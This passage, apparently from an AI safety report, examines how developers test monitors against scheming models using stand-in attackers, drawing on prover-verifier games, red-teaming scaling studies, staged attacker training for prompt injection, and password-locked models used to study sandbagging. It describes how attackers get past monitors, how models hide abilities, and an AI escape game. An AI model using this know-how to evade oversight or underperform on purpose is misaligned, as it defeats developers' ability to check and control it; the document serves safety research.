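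GPT-Red tries to make another model misbehave, whereas a scheming model would misbehave itself and try to keep a monitor from noticing. The published experiments closest to the scheming case are prover-verifier games, in which one model, the prover, writes solutions to problems and another, the verifier, judges whether they are correct.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, ran a prover-verifier game at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. They wanted solutions that people could check easily, but their method also produced a prover trained to attack and a verifier trained to resist it. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier of correct solutions when its role is "helpful" and of incorrect solutions when its role is "sneaky".

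This setup corresponds fairly directly to monitoring. The helpful prover is like an honest agent, and the sneaky prover is like a stand-in attacker. A wrong solution that the verifier accepts is a miss, and a correct one that it rejects is a false alarm.

Let v(z) be the verifier's score for solution z, from 0 to 1, and let c(z) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let h and s be the helpful and sneaky provers' solutions to a problem. The verifier's reward is

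R = −½ × average of ℓ(v(h), c(h)) − ½ × average of ℓ(v(s), c(s)),

where ℓ is a penalty that is zero when the score matches the truth and positive otherwise. For example, if the penalty is the squared difference, and the verifier gives 0.9 to a correct helpful solution and 0.6 to a wrong sneaky one, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.36 and the reward is −0.185. Most of the loss comes from being partly fooled. The verifier cannot escape it by rejecting everything, because it would then pay for rejecting the helpful prover's correct solutions. In practice Kirchner and colleagues used a variant that trains the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.

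They proved that if the verifier moves first and the provers always play a best response, then at equilibrium the helpful prover gives only correct solutions, the verifier accepts all of them, and no sneaky prover can fool it. A developer would like the same guarantee for a monitor, but the proof assumes that a prover can produce any solution and always finds the best one, and neither is guaranteed in real training.

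In practice, training went in rounds. In each round, the verifier trained on solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds, and then a prover trained against that verifier. Both models returned to their starting point before each round, and only the verifier's training examples changed. Each verifier therefore faced a prover whose solutions it had never seen, whereas GPT-5.6 did not face such a prover.

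Kirchner and colleagues measured a verifier's strength by how many training steps a sneaky prover needed to fool it. An attack counted as successful when nearly all the sneaky prover's answers were wrong and the verifier rated them as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. In case sharing a model with the helpful prover was holding the sneaky prover back, they also trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards. All three generally needed more steps to fool the verifier in later rounds.

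The outcome depended heavily on the verifier's size, measured by the compute used to train it before the game.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Training became unstable |
| One thousandth | Harder to fool over time, but two of the three attacks still worked until round 4 |
| One hundredth | No attack worked after the initial round within 8,000 steps |
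| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust from round to round |

It is encouraging that a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute could resist attack at all. But a longer or different search might succeed where these 8,000 steps failed, and Kirchner and colleagues say their attacks were far from complete. Checking a school mathematics solution is also much easier than judging whether a long series of computer commands serves a hidden purpose.

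The equal-sized verifier's failure is surprising because larger verifiers had otherwise done better. Poorly chosen training settings may have caused it. Kirchner and colleagues also suggest that a prover very similar to its verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. If so, training will probably help a monitor less when developers build it from the same model as the agent it watches.

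Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the prover's role first, so that a sneaky prover got credit for being convincing only if its answer was wrong. The number of steps needed to fool the verifier then fell over several rounds before rising again. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers had developed different writing styles, so the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of checking the mathematics. A monitor trained on a stand-in's attacks could likewise learn to spot the stand-in's habits.

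Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became fewer and subtler. People checking its solutions under time pressure also identified these mistakes less accurately, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. If the effect is real, attacks that get past a well-trained monitor may be especially hard for reviewers to judge.

The method relies on knowing the right answers. Training can reward a sneaky prover for a wrong solution because a simple program can check the final number. Developers have no simple check for a stand-in that plants subtle flaws in software.

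### Separating the solution from the explanation

Training Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover to be easy to check made it less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to get the answers right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work. They train a solver only to find correct answers. A faithful translator then rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, keeping the same answer, while a sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers.

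With small open models, the solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the faithful translator nearly matched it at 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. They note that the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference. They did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

Kim and Lee's more useful change for monitor tests is to tell the sneaky translator the correct answer, so that it can avoid that answer without first solving the problem. An ordinary sneaky prover can fail because it is bad at deceiving the verifier or because it is bad at mathematics, and the results do not separate the two. Giving a stand-in for a scheming model whatever it needs for the harmful part of its task would similarly make its failures easier to attribute to the monitor's strength.

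The sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing arguments in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee reported only two rounds. In Go, some defenders seemed robust for a round or more before a later adversary beat them, so two rounds are too few to tell whether the verifier would have kept improving.

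## How strong the attacker must be relative to its target

A monitor may have to watch a model more capable than itself, and the stand-in attacker used to test the monitor may be less capable than that model. The capability gap is the attacker's general ability minus the target's, measured on a common scale.

Two of these gaps matter in a monitor test, the stand-in's lead over the monitor and the scheming model's lead over it. If more capable attackers succeed more often, a scheming model that is more capable than the stand-in will get past the monitor more often than the stand-in did, and the test will make the monitor look safer than it is. Developers cannot always fix this by choosing a stronger stand-in, because the model they have most reason to worry about is usually their newest and most capable. They therefore need to know how fast attack success rises with capability, and whether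 anything else can make up for using a weaker stand-in.

### How attack success changes with the gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target to measure how their relative strength affects attempts to get a language model to comply with harmful requests. The 22 attackers were open models of very different sizes, and the 29 targets also included closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers made sure the attackers would not refuse to take part, but did not train them to attack. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 requests.

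The measure of general ability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. An attacker's average success rate across all targets rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Against most individual targets, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve. It was low for attackers much weaker than the target, high for attackers much stronger than it, and rose most steeply in between.

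A straight line cannot describe a success rate over its whole range, because it would eventually run below 0% or above 100%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore converted the exam scores and success rates to logits before fitting a line. The logit of a proportion p is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A proportion of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.9 has a logit of about 2.2, and 0.99 has one of about 4.6. Proportions below one half have negative logits. On this scale, going from 0.90 to 0.99 is a much bigger step than going from 0.50 to 0.59, which suits exam scores because the last few questions are usually the hardest. The model has two parts:

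gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(attack success rate) = k × gap + b.

The slope k measures how quickly success rises with the gap, and b sets the success rate when the two scores are equal. Panfilov and colleagues fitted both numbers separately for each target.

For example, the attacker Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.40 on the exam and the target Qwen-2.5-72B scores 0.63. For this target, k is 2.05 and b is 2.83, so

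gap = −0.41 − 0.53 = −0.94

logit(attack success rate) = 2.05 × (−0.94) + 2.83 = 0.90.

A logit of 0.90 corresponds to a success rate of about 71%. The same calculation for other pairs gives the figures below.

| Attacker (exam score) | Predicted success against Qwen-2.5-72B (0.63) | Predicted success against Llama-2-70B (0.33) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-7B (0.21) | 27% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.40) | 71% | 7% |
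| Qwen-2.5-72B (0.62) | 94% | 14% |

The attacker's ability matters a great deal against Qwen-2.5-72B. A developer who tested it only with Vicuna-7B as the attacker would badly underestimate what a stronger attacker could do. But an attacker weaker than its target can still be dangerous. By this formula, an attacker with a score of only 0.30 would succeed against Qwen-2.5-72B about half the time if given 25 tries.

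### Exceptions and the forecast for human red teams

Llama-2-70B is much less able than Qwen-2.5-72B but far harder to attack. It is one of four early Llama models that resisted attacks much better than their exam scores would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training, which also made the Llama 2 models refuse some harmless requests. Later Llama models resisted about as well as their scores would suggest. A monitor could similarly be harder to fool than its ability would suggest because it flags a great deal, which would give it a high false alarm rate.

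The curves also fitted the strongest targets less well. The curve for o3 explained only 29% of the variation in success rates, compared with 79% for Qwen-2.5-72B. However, a curve fitted only to the Qwen models came close to the actual success rates against closed models. The general trend therefore seems sound, but it would be unwise to rely on the curves for exact success rates against frontier models.

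Attack success correlated most strongly with exam scores in social sciences such as psychology, and less strongly with those in science and engineering. This makes sense for attacks that rely on persuasion, but hiding a flaw in a program probably depends more on programming skill. The best attacker for one monitor test may therefore not be the best for another.

Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human attacker would score 0.898 on the exam and used their curves to predict that human red teams would succeed less often as models surpassed that score. They treated human attackers' ability as fixed, although they note that people learn from one attack to the next. In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 study, human red-teamers still succeeded in every scenario they attempted.

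The forecast has held up reasonably well since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks from a public human red-teaming competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these attacks were replayed, and the people who wrote them might do better if they could adapt to the new models.

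### Ratings for attackers and overseers

Panfilov and colleagues studied targets that an outsider was trying to misuse. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, came closer to monitoring by having language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an attacker:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
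- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The debaters count as the attackers and the judge as the overseer.
- In Backdoor Code, the attacker hides a flaw in a program and the overseer has to spot it.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to prevent it, and another model narrates what happens.

The researchers gave each model an Elo rating for each role in each game. Elo ratings come from chess and predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the attacker's rating is A and the overseer's is G, then

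probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. If the attacker is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins 1 time in 11, or about 9%. So a stand-in with the same rating as the monitor would get past it 50% of the time in testing, while a scheming model rated 400 points higher would get past it about 91% of the time.

This formula uses skill at the particular game, not general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected a model's rating at a game to depend on its general ability in three stages. The game rating stays on a low plateau while the model is too weak to play at all, then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and levels off once the model plays as well as anyone can, as experts at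 noughts and crosses do. Models that wrote programs to play a simple counting game followed this pattern, and the best of them reached the high plateau by finding the perfect strategy.

The high plateau helps testers where it exists. If there are only a few ways to disguise a certain kind of theft, and the stand-in already uses the best of them, a more able scheming model could do no better. But a developer would need evidence that the stand-in had reached the plateau. Similar results from increasingly able attackers would suggest this without proving it. In Go, adversaries that seemed to have stopped improving had become stuck before reaching their limit.

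In three of the four games (Mafia, Debate and Wargames), gains in general ability helped the overseers more than the attackers. In Debate and Wargames, these gains made little difference to the attackers. The result was more worrying in Backdoor Code, the game most like monitoring a coding agent, where attackers improved much faster than overseers as general ability rose.

Even in Backdoor Code, the overseers caught about the same share of working flaws whichever attacker had written them. The more able attackers produced more working flaws but did not hide them better. A weak stand-in would therefore have given roughly the right miss rate in this game but underestimated the harm, since the miss rate counts only flaws that worked. This probably would not hold for current models, because the flaws were simple and often obvious to people, and the models tested dated from early 2025 or before.

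### Overseeing a stronger model in steps

If a single monitor is too weak for the model it has to watch, developers might use nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Each newly trusted model could also serve as a stand-in attacker for testing the next monitor. But every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

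Suppose the final model is 400 points more able than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the game favours neither side, overseeing the final model in a single step succeeds about 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time, so adding the step lowers the overall chance of success.

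Now suppose the game gives overseers a 300-point advantage. In a single step, the overseer is effectively 100 points behind and succeeds 36% of the time. With two steps, each overseer is effectively 100 points ahead and succeeds 64% of the time, so both succeed 41% of the time. A third step would lower the overall success rate to 38%. Nested oversight therefore helps when the task already favours the overseer, but only up to a certain number of steps.

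Engels and colleagues applied this reasoning to their four games, choosing the best number of steps for each. With a general gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final model, they estimated these chances that oversight would succeed:

| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---:|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The figure makes debate look much safer than the other games, but a random player almost never wins those. Debate may still have an advantage, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments in which judges were less accurate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, than with two debaters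 on opposite sides. A monitor is usually in the position of the judge with a single adviser, because it reads the agent's own account of its work and nobody argues the other side.

The estimates for all four games are rough. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so any figure for a 400-point gap assumes the trends continue beyond the data. The figures are also probably too optimistic, because the attackers were following instructions and had not been trained for their role.

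### What newer models show

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a near-replication of Panfilov and colleagues' study, using models from 2026. Their attackers tried to plant instructions that would make an agent take a harmless action unrelated to its task. As in the earlier study, the attackers had no special training. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the separate safeguards that normally protect the Gemini models. The table shows the percentage of 100 scenarios in which each attacker succeeded within 150 tries.

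| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

Gemini 4 Argon, the most capable attacker, did best against every target. The three Flash models differed little from each other, so the results do not form a smooth curve, but they support the general finding that more capable attackers succeed more often.

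The last two rows are the most useful for choosing a stand-in. A developer who had tested Gemini 4 Argon with any of the three weaker models would have recorded no successful attacks. A copy of the target succeeded in 13% of scenarios, and in 34% when Kurakin and colleagues allowed up to 320 tries.

Every attacker succeeded against Kimi K3, a capable open-weight model, more than 90% of the time. Kimi K3 is much easier to attack than its ability would suggest, the opposite of the early Llama models. Newer versions of a model are not always harder to attack. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Claude Fable 5.1 was easier to attack than Fable 5, although it also faced a newer attacker. A developer therefore cannot assume that switching a monitor to a more capable model will make it harder to fool.

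### Why a weak player can beat a strong one

The Go results seem to contradict all this, because the adversaries that beat superhuman programs lost to amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent these results. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so each would need a higher rating than the one it beats, which is impossible. A single rating for each player works only if a player who beats a strong opponent can also be expected to beat a weaker one.

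The most likely explanation is that general ability predicts the success of attackers that have not been trained to attack, while training against a fixed target can make up for a lack of it. Without that training, an attacker has to rely on what it already knows, so it helps to know more and reason better. But an attacker that plays the same target thousands of times can find a weakness by trial and error, even if its general ability is low. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curves would not capture a weak model that became a much stronger attacker through training. They considered this less of a concern at the time because attackers trained against one model often did poorly against newer ones.

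*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that such training can work on current language models. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to plant instructions for agents running on two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. Training directly against either version failed because the attacker never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. After training in stages, starting with an easier target, the attacker succeeded within ten tries in 93.8% of test cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

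This attacker did surprisingly well for a small model trained by university researchers. It was also new to GPT-5.6, which had been trained against OpenAI's own attacker, GPT-Red. GPT-Red had succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. The scenarios were different, so the two success rates are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to rely on the attacker that helped train a defence when testing it.

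What the attacker learned also partly transferred to other models, so an attacker does not have to train against the exact model it will face. Without further training, it succeeded within ten tries in 22% to 95% of cases against six other models. Yin and colleagues then trained it further against one of them, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and its success rate rose from 35.5% to 82.3%.

Experience can help an attacker even when its weights do not change. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, attackers targeted Gemini 3.8 Flash, either with or without a record of what had worked in earlier scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash, attacking a copy of itself, succeeded in 9% of scenarios without a record and 39% when it built one up. Gemini 4 Argon went from 65% to 95%. The weaker attacker with a record still did worse than the stronger attacker without one.

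The gap in strength between attacker and target still matters for trained attackers, because it affects whether they ever get their first success. Yin and colleagues found that training in stages was not enough by itself. The attacker reached only 1.4% against Luna when they started with a target that was too easy, and only 1.6% against Terra when they skipped the intermediate stage. A developer who saw either result might have attributed it to the attacker's small size or the target's strength, when the cause was the order of training.

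Training against a monitor also cannot teach an attacker every skill it needs. A small model might learn which actions a monitor overlooks but still be unable to write a subtle flaw into a large program. Planting instructions takes only a short piece of text, so it favours a small attacker. For harder tasks, testers can give the stand-in a finished flaw, as Kim and Lee supplied the correct answer, and test only whether it can get the flaw past the monitor.

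This explanation could be tested directly by training models of several sizes against the same monitor with the same amount of compute. If the small models remained as far behind the untrained large ones as before, training would not be making up for lower ability, and the explanation would be wrong. It would also cast doubt on the explanation if more able untrained attackers stopped doing better than less able ones. More likely, training would improve all the models and the largest would still perform best. In that case, a trained weak model could reveal a monitor's flaws but could not stand in for a trained strong one.

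### Choosing a model to build the attacker from

A developer testing a monitor before using it on a new agent has three main choices of attacker: an older model the developer trusts, a copy of the new model, or a copy trained to attack. A successful attack by any of them shows a weakness in the monitor. If the attacks fail, the choice of attacker determines which scheming models the developer can rule out.

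An older trusted model has no hidden reason to do badly, so the developer can be fairly confident that it is trying. But its failures are weak evidence of how a more able attacker would do, as the three Flash models' results against Gemini 4 Argon showed. At best, the harm it does is an upper limit on the harm that scheming models would do if they were no more able and had no more practice. That may be enough to judge a monitor that watches a weak agent. If the agent is new and much more capable, the test can find flaws in the monitor but cannot show that the monitor is safe.

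A copy of the model under suspicion has the same general ability as the original, so the gap in ability between it and the monitor is the same. It also has the same knowledge, including anything the original learned in training about how monitors work. If the copy tries as hard as it can and gets at least as many tries as the original, the harm it does is a reasonable upper limit on the harm the original would do without practice. But if the original is scheming, the copy may be too, and may hold back. A copy also cannot represent an original that has found a way to practise.

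A copy trained to attack can stand in for a scheming model that has practised, as long as the training works. GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to attack, succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 did when instructed to attack. Training a copy comes closest to a best response, so it gives the best chance of finding an upper limit on harm that holds for the original model. But a trained copy can settle on a few attacks or get stuck, and then it may do less harm than the model it started from.

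Developers should therefore run the untrained copy as well and use the higher result. Suppose the older model gets past the monitor in 2% of attempts, the untrained copy in 10% and the trained copy in 6%, and each success does equal harm. The developer should plan for at least 10% and treat the 6% as a sign that the training went wrong. If the trained copy instead reaches 25%, the developer should use that figure, and the difference between the untrained and trained copies shows how much a scheming model could gain from practice.

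Training the older model is also worthwhile. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that a trained weak model may find flaws that an untrained strong one misses, and a trusted model is less likely to underperform on purpose. If it finds no flaws, the developer still has to test with a trained copy of the new model, because the older model may have been too weak to find any.

These results do not automatically carry over to a more capable agent. When a developer upgrades the agent but keeps the monitor, the capability gap between them changes, so the developer needs to build a new attacker from the new model.

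## When the attacker does not show its full ability

Even a stand-in attacker built from the newest model may not use all of its ability in a test. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do and what testers get it to do. Suppose a stand-in could get past a monitor in 30% of its attempts but does so in only 10%. The elicitation gap is then 20 percentage points, and a developer who relies on the 10% figure will expect only a third as many successful attacks as the model could carry out.

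### Why a model falls short

Testers may give a model poor instructions or poor tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a METR finding that better elicitation changed results on some agent tasks much more than a newer version of the model did. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which the same model passed from about 20% to 80% of 89 command-line tasks, depending on the software that gave it tools and organised its work.

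A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The table separates sandbagging from unintentional causes of underperformance.

| Cause | What happens in a monitor test | Does more effort help? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor instructions or tools | The attacker misunderstands its goal or cannot run the programs it needs | Usually |
| Too little compute | Success is still rising when the test ends | Usually |
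| Refusal | The attacker declines to do harm | Usually, since testers can see the refusals and train against them |
| Failed search | Training settles on a weak attack, as it did in Go | Sometimes, but a fresh start may help more than a longer run |
| Deliberate underperformance | Attacks fail in the way a weaker model's would | Not reliably |

Sandbagging is hard to recognise because testers have to measure it against an ability they may not know, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out. If a model solves 40% of the tasks, that score doesn't show whether it could have solved 80%.

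Developers' plans for elicitation mostly address causes other than deliberate underperformance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that lists fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), better prompts, tools and teams of models working together. The framework matches this effort to the resources of people who might misuse the model. That makes sense when the concern is an outsider trying to get the model to succeed, but in a monitor test the concern is the model itself, and more tools will not help if it deliberately underperforms.

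### Password-locked models

To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model with a hidden ability that they can measure. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. These are model organisms, meaning models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it.

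The researchers started with a capable model and a much weaker one. They then trained the capable model on many problems with this rule:

target answer = a strong answer if the prompt contains the password, and the weak model's answer otherwise.

For example, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter programming model to write code like a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained a password. Most of the training prompts without the real password contained a wrong one, so that extra text alone would not unlock the model's full ability. The researchers could then measure that ability with the password and try to recover it without the password.

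Greenblatt and colleagues tested programming, mathematics, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and a multiple-choice exam. In the first three, where the model writes a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. The exam required a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest that this is because a one-letter answer contains less information than a long one and is easier to memorise.

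Unlocking also spread to other skills. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on one branch of mathematics, its performance on the other branches recovered just as well. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one unlocked the other. This worked even when each subject had its own password, although on the exam, how much the unlocking spread depended on the subject. The model seems to have learned from the demonstrations to give right answers in general, not just in one subject.

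The results were less encouraging when the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their full ability, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 safety evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

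The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on 64 of the best answers from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that was very bad at mathematics, and so rarely produced a right answer to learn from. When the locked model imitated random text instead, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

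One worry about all these results is that fine-tuning may create only a shallow lock, which more fine-tuning can easily undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models on an artificial task. Models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later, but they could still be unlocked. The researchers also warn that a real model's hidden skills may be harder to bring out than these were, because they had trained the capable models to be especially good at each task before hiding the skill.

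### Skills that nobody can demonstrate

Weak demonstrations are most of a problem when a model is better at something than any person, because people can then only offer demonstrations that are worse than what the model can do.

OpenAI researchers studied a version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where they trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. The strong model typically ended up between the weak model's level and its own full ability. They measured how far it got by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

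share recovered = (P − W) / (S − W),

where W is the weak model's score, S is the strong model's score at full ability, and P is the strong model's score after it has learned from the weak one. If W is 60%, S is 90% and P is 72%, the strong model has recovered 40% of the gap.

The researchers could calculate S because they had the correct answers. A tester without them would see the model improve from 60% to 72% but would have no sign that 90% was possible. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that in such cases the failure may go unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe.

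The same could happen in a monitor test. Suppose a very capable model could hide a flaw in a program more subtly than any human expert. If testers train it as a stand-in using attacks that people wrote, it may become somewhat better than those people but still fall well short of its full ability. The monitor would catch these weaker attacks, and the testers would overestimate how good the monitor is.

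Reinforcement learning can get around this if testers can check whether an attack did harm and escaped the monitor. But the attacker needs an occasional success to learn from, as Yin and colleagues' small model did. It may never get one if the monitor is very good or the attacker always fails on purpose.

### Later studies disagree about fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods of drawing out a model's hidden skills. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting could unlock some of these skills, but only fine-tuning worked on programming, and pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

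Le and colleagues then locked eleven models of their own, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the difference between locked and unlocked performance. (A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password.) But on a twelfth model, with a different kind of lock, fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

That model had also gone through circuit-breaking, a kind of training that changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers when the password is missing. In ordinary locks, Le and colleagues found a measurable quantity inside the model that is low when the model is locked and high when it is unlocked. Accuracy jumps once the quantity crosses a threshold. Their own method, grafting, sets this quantity to the value it has when the model answers honestly. On all eleven ordinary locks, grafting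 worked about as well as fine-tuning. It did not help with the circuit-broken model, because circuit-breaking disrupts the activity again at later stages of the computation and grafting sets the quantity only once. The model still had the skill, since it answered almost as well as ever with the password.

The results in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) do not fit the pattern suggested by the evidence so far, that fine-tuning defeats simple locks but fails on more thorough ones. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tested four locked versions of the Mistral model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, two with ordinary locks and two with circuit-breaking. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly without the password. Guessing would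 score about 25%.

| Method | Ordinary lock, base model | Ordinary lock, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beginning the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
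| Adjusting selected parts of the network | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Fine-tuning did badly on the ordinary locks, where Le and colleagues would have expected it to succeed, and did better on one of the circuit-broken models. Beginning the model's answer for it worked much better than fine-tuning on both ordinary locks, so the skill was still accessible. Le and colleagues also recovered 94% and 99% of the hidden performance from Hofstätter's two ordinary Mistral locks by grafting.

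The most likely explanation is that Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on too little data. Their main experiments used four demonstrations, and if they used as few here, the result agrees with that of Greenblatt and colleagues, who needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B to underperform and then fine-tuned it. Its average score rose from 64% with four demonstrations to 74% with sixteen, and the results varied far less between runs. Another possible explanation is that the demonstrations came from a general-knowledge exam, while Hofstätter's lock covers questions about hazardous knowledge, so the locked model may not have connected the two.

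The locks also differ. Greenblatt's locked models imitate a weaker model, so they still get some answers right. Hofstätter's learned to give wrong answers, which may leave training fewer correct answers to reinforce. Circuit-breaking can vary in strength between models, which would explain why fine-tuning failed on Le's version but not on one of Hofstätter's.

Scoring can also overstate how much ability an unlocked model has recovered. When Le and colleagues grafted one of Hofstätter's circuit-broken models, it seemed to recover 89% of its hidden performance when they scored only which answer letter it preferred, but 35% when they let it write freely and required the text to make sense. A stand-in attacker has to write working programs, so a multiple-choice score is weak evidence that it has recovered its full ability.

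### What auditors could tell

In all these studies, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify such models without being told. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A separate blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how they had been trained.

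To make the task hard, the red team gave two of the honest models odd habits that might look suspicious and trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real weaker model so that their mistakes would look natural. The blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the five models without training them, then another 80 in which it could fine-tune them on up to sixteen demonstrations for each task. It could also study a small model that it knew to be honest. To win, it had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model no more than 50%.

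| Model | What it really was | Estimated chance of sandbagging, before training | After training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

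The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than guessing. In the first phase it trusted only Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers. It had relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts, but some prompts improved the honest models' performance as much as the sandbaggers'. A tool that checked the models' internal activity for signs of deception flagged Cedar, but the team did not trust the tool enough to act on its result, partly because Baobab's double negatives also triggered it.

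Fine-tuning worked much better. Training on a single correct demonstration brought Cedar up to its full ability, and sometimes above it, on each task the blue team tried. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it after the game, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points. This is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show that the blue team would have won with it, because the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging.

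Training Cedar and Oak on one task sometimes restored ability they were hiding on another. Cedar's hacking score rose 17 points after training on a science question, much as Greenblatt's models had recovered across subjects. But Oak, which hid only one skill, gained almost nothing on that skill from training on other tasks. Training models not to refuse requests had unlocked some of them in earlier research, but it did not raise Cedar's or Oak's scores.

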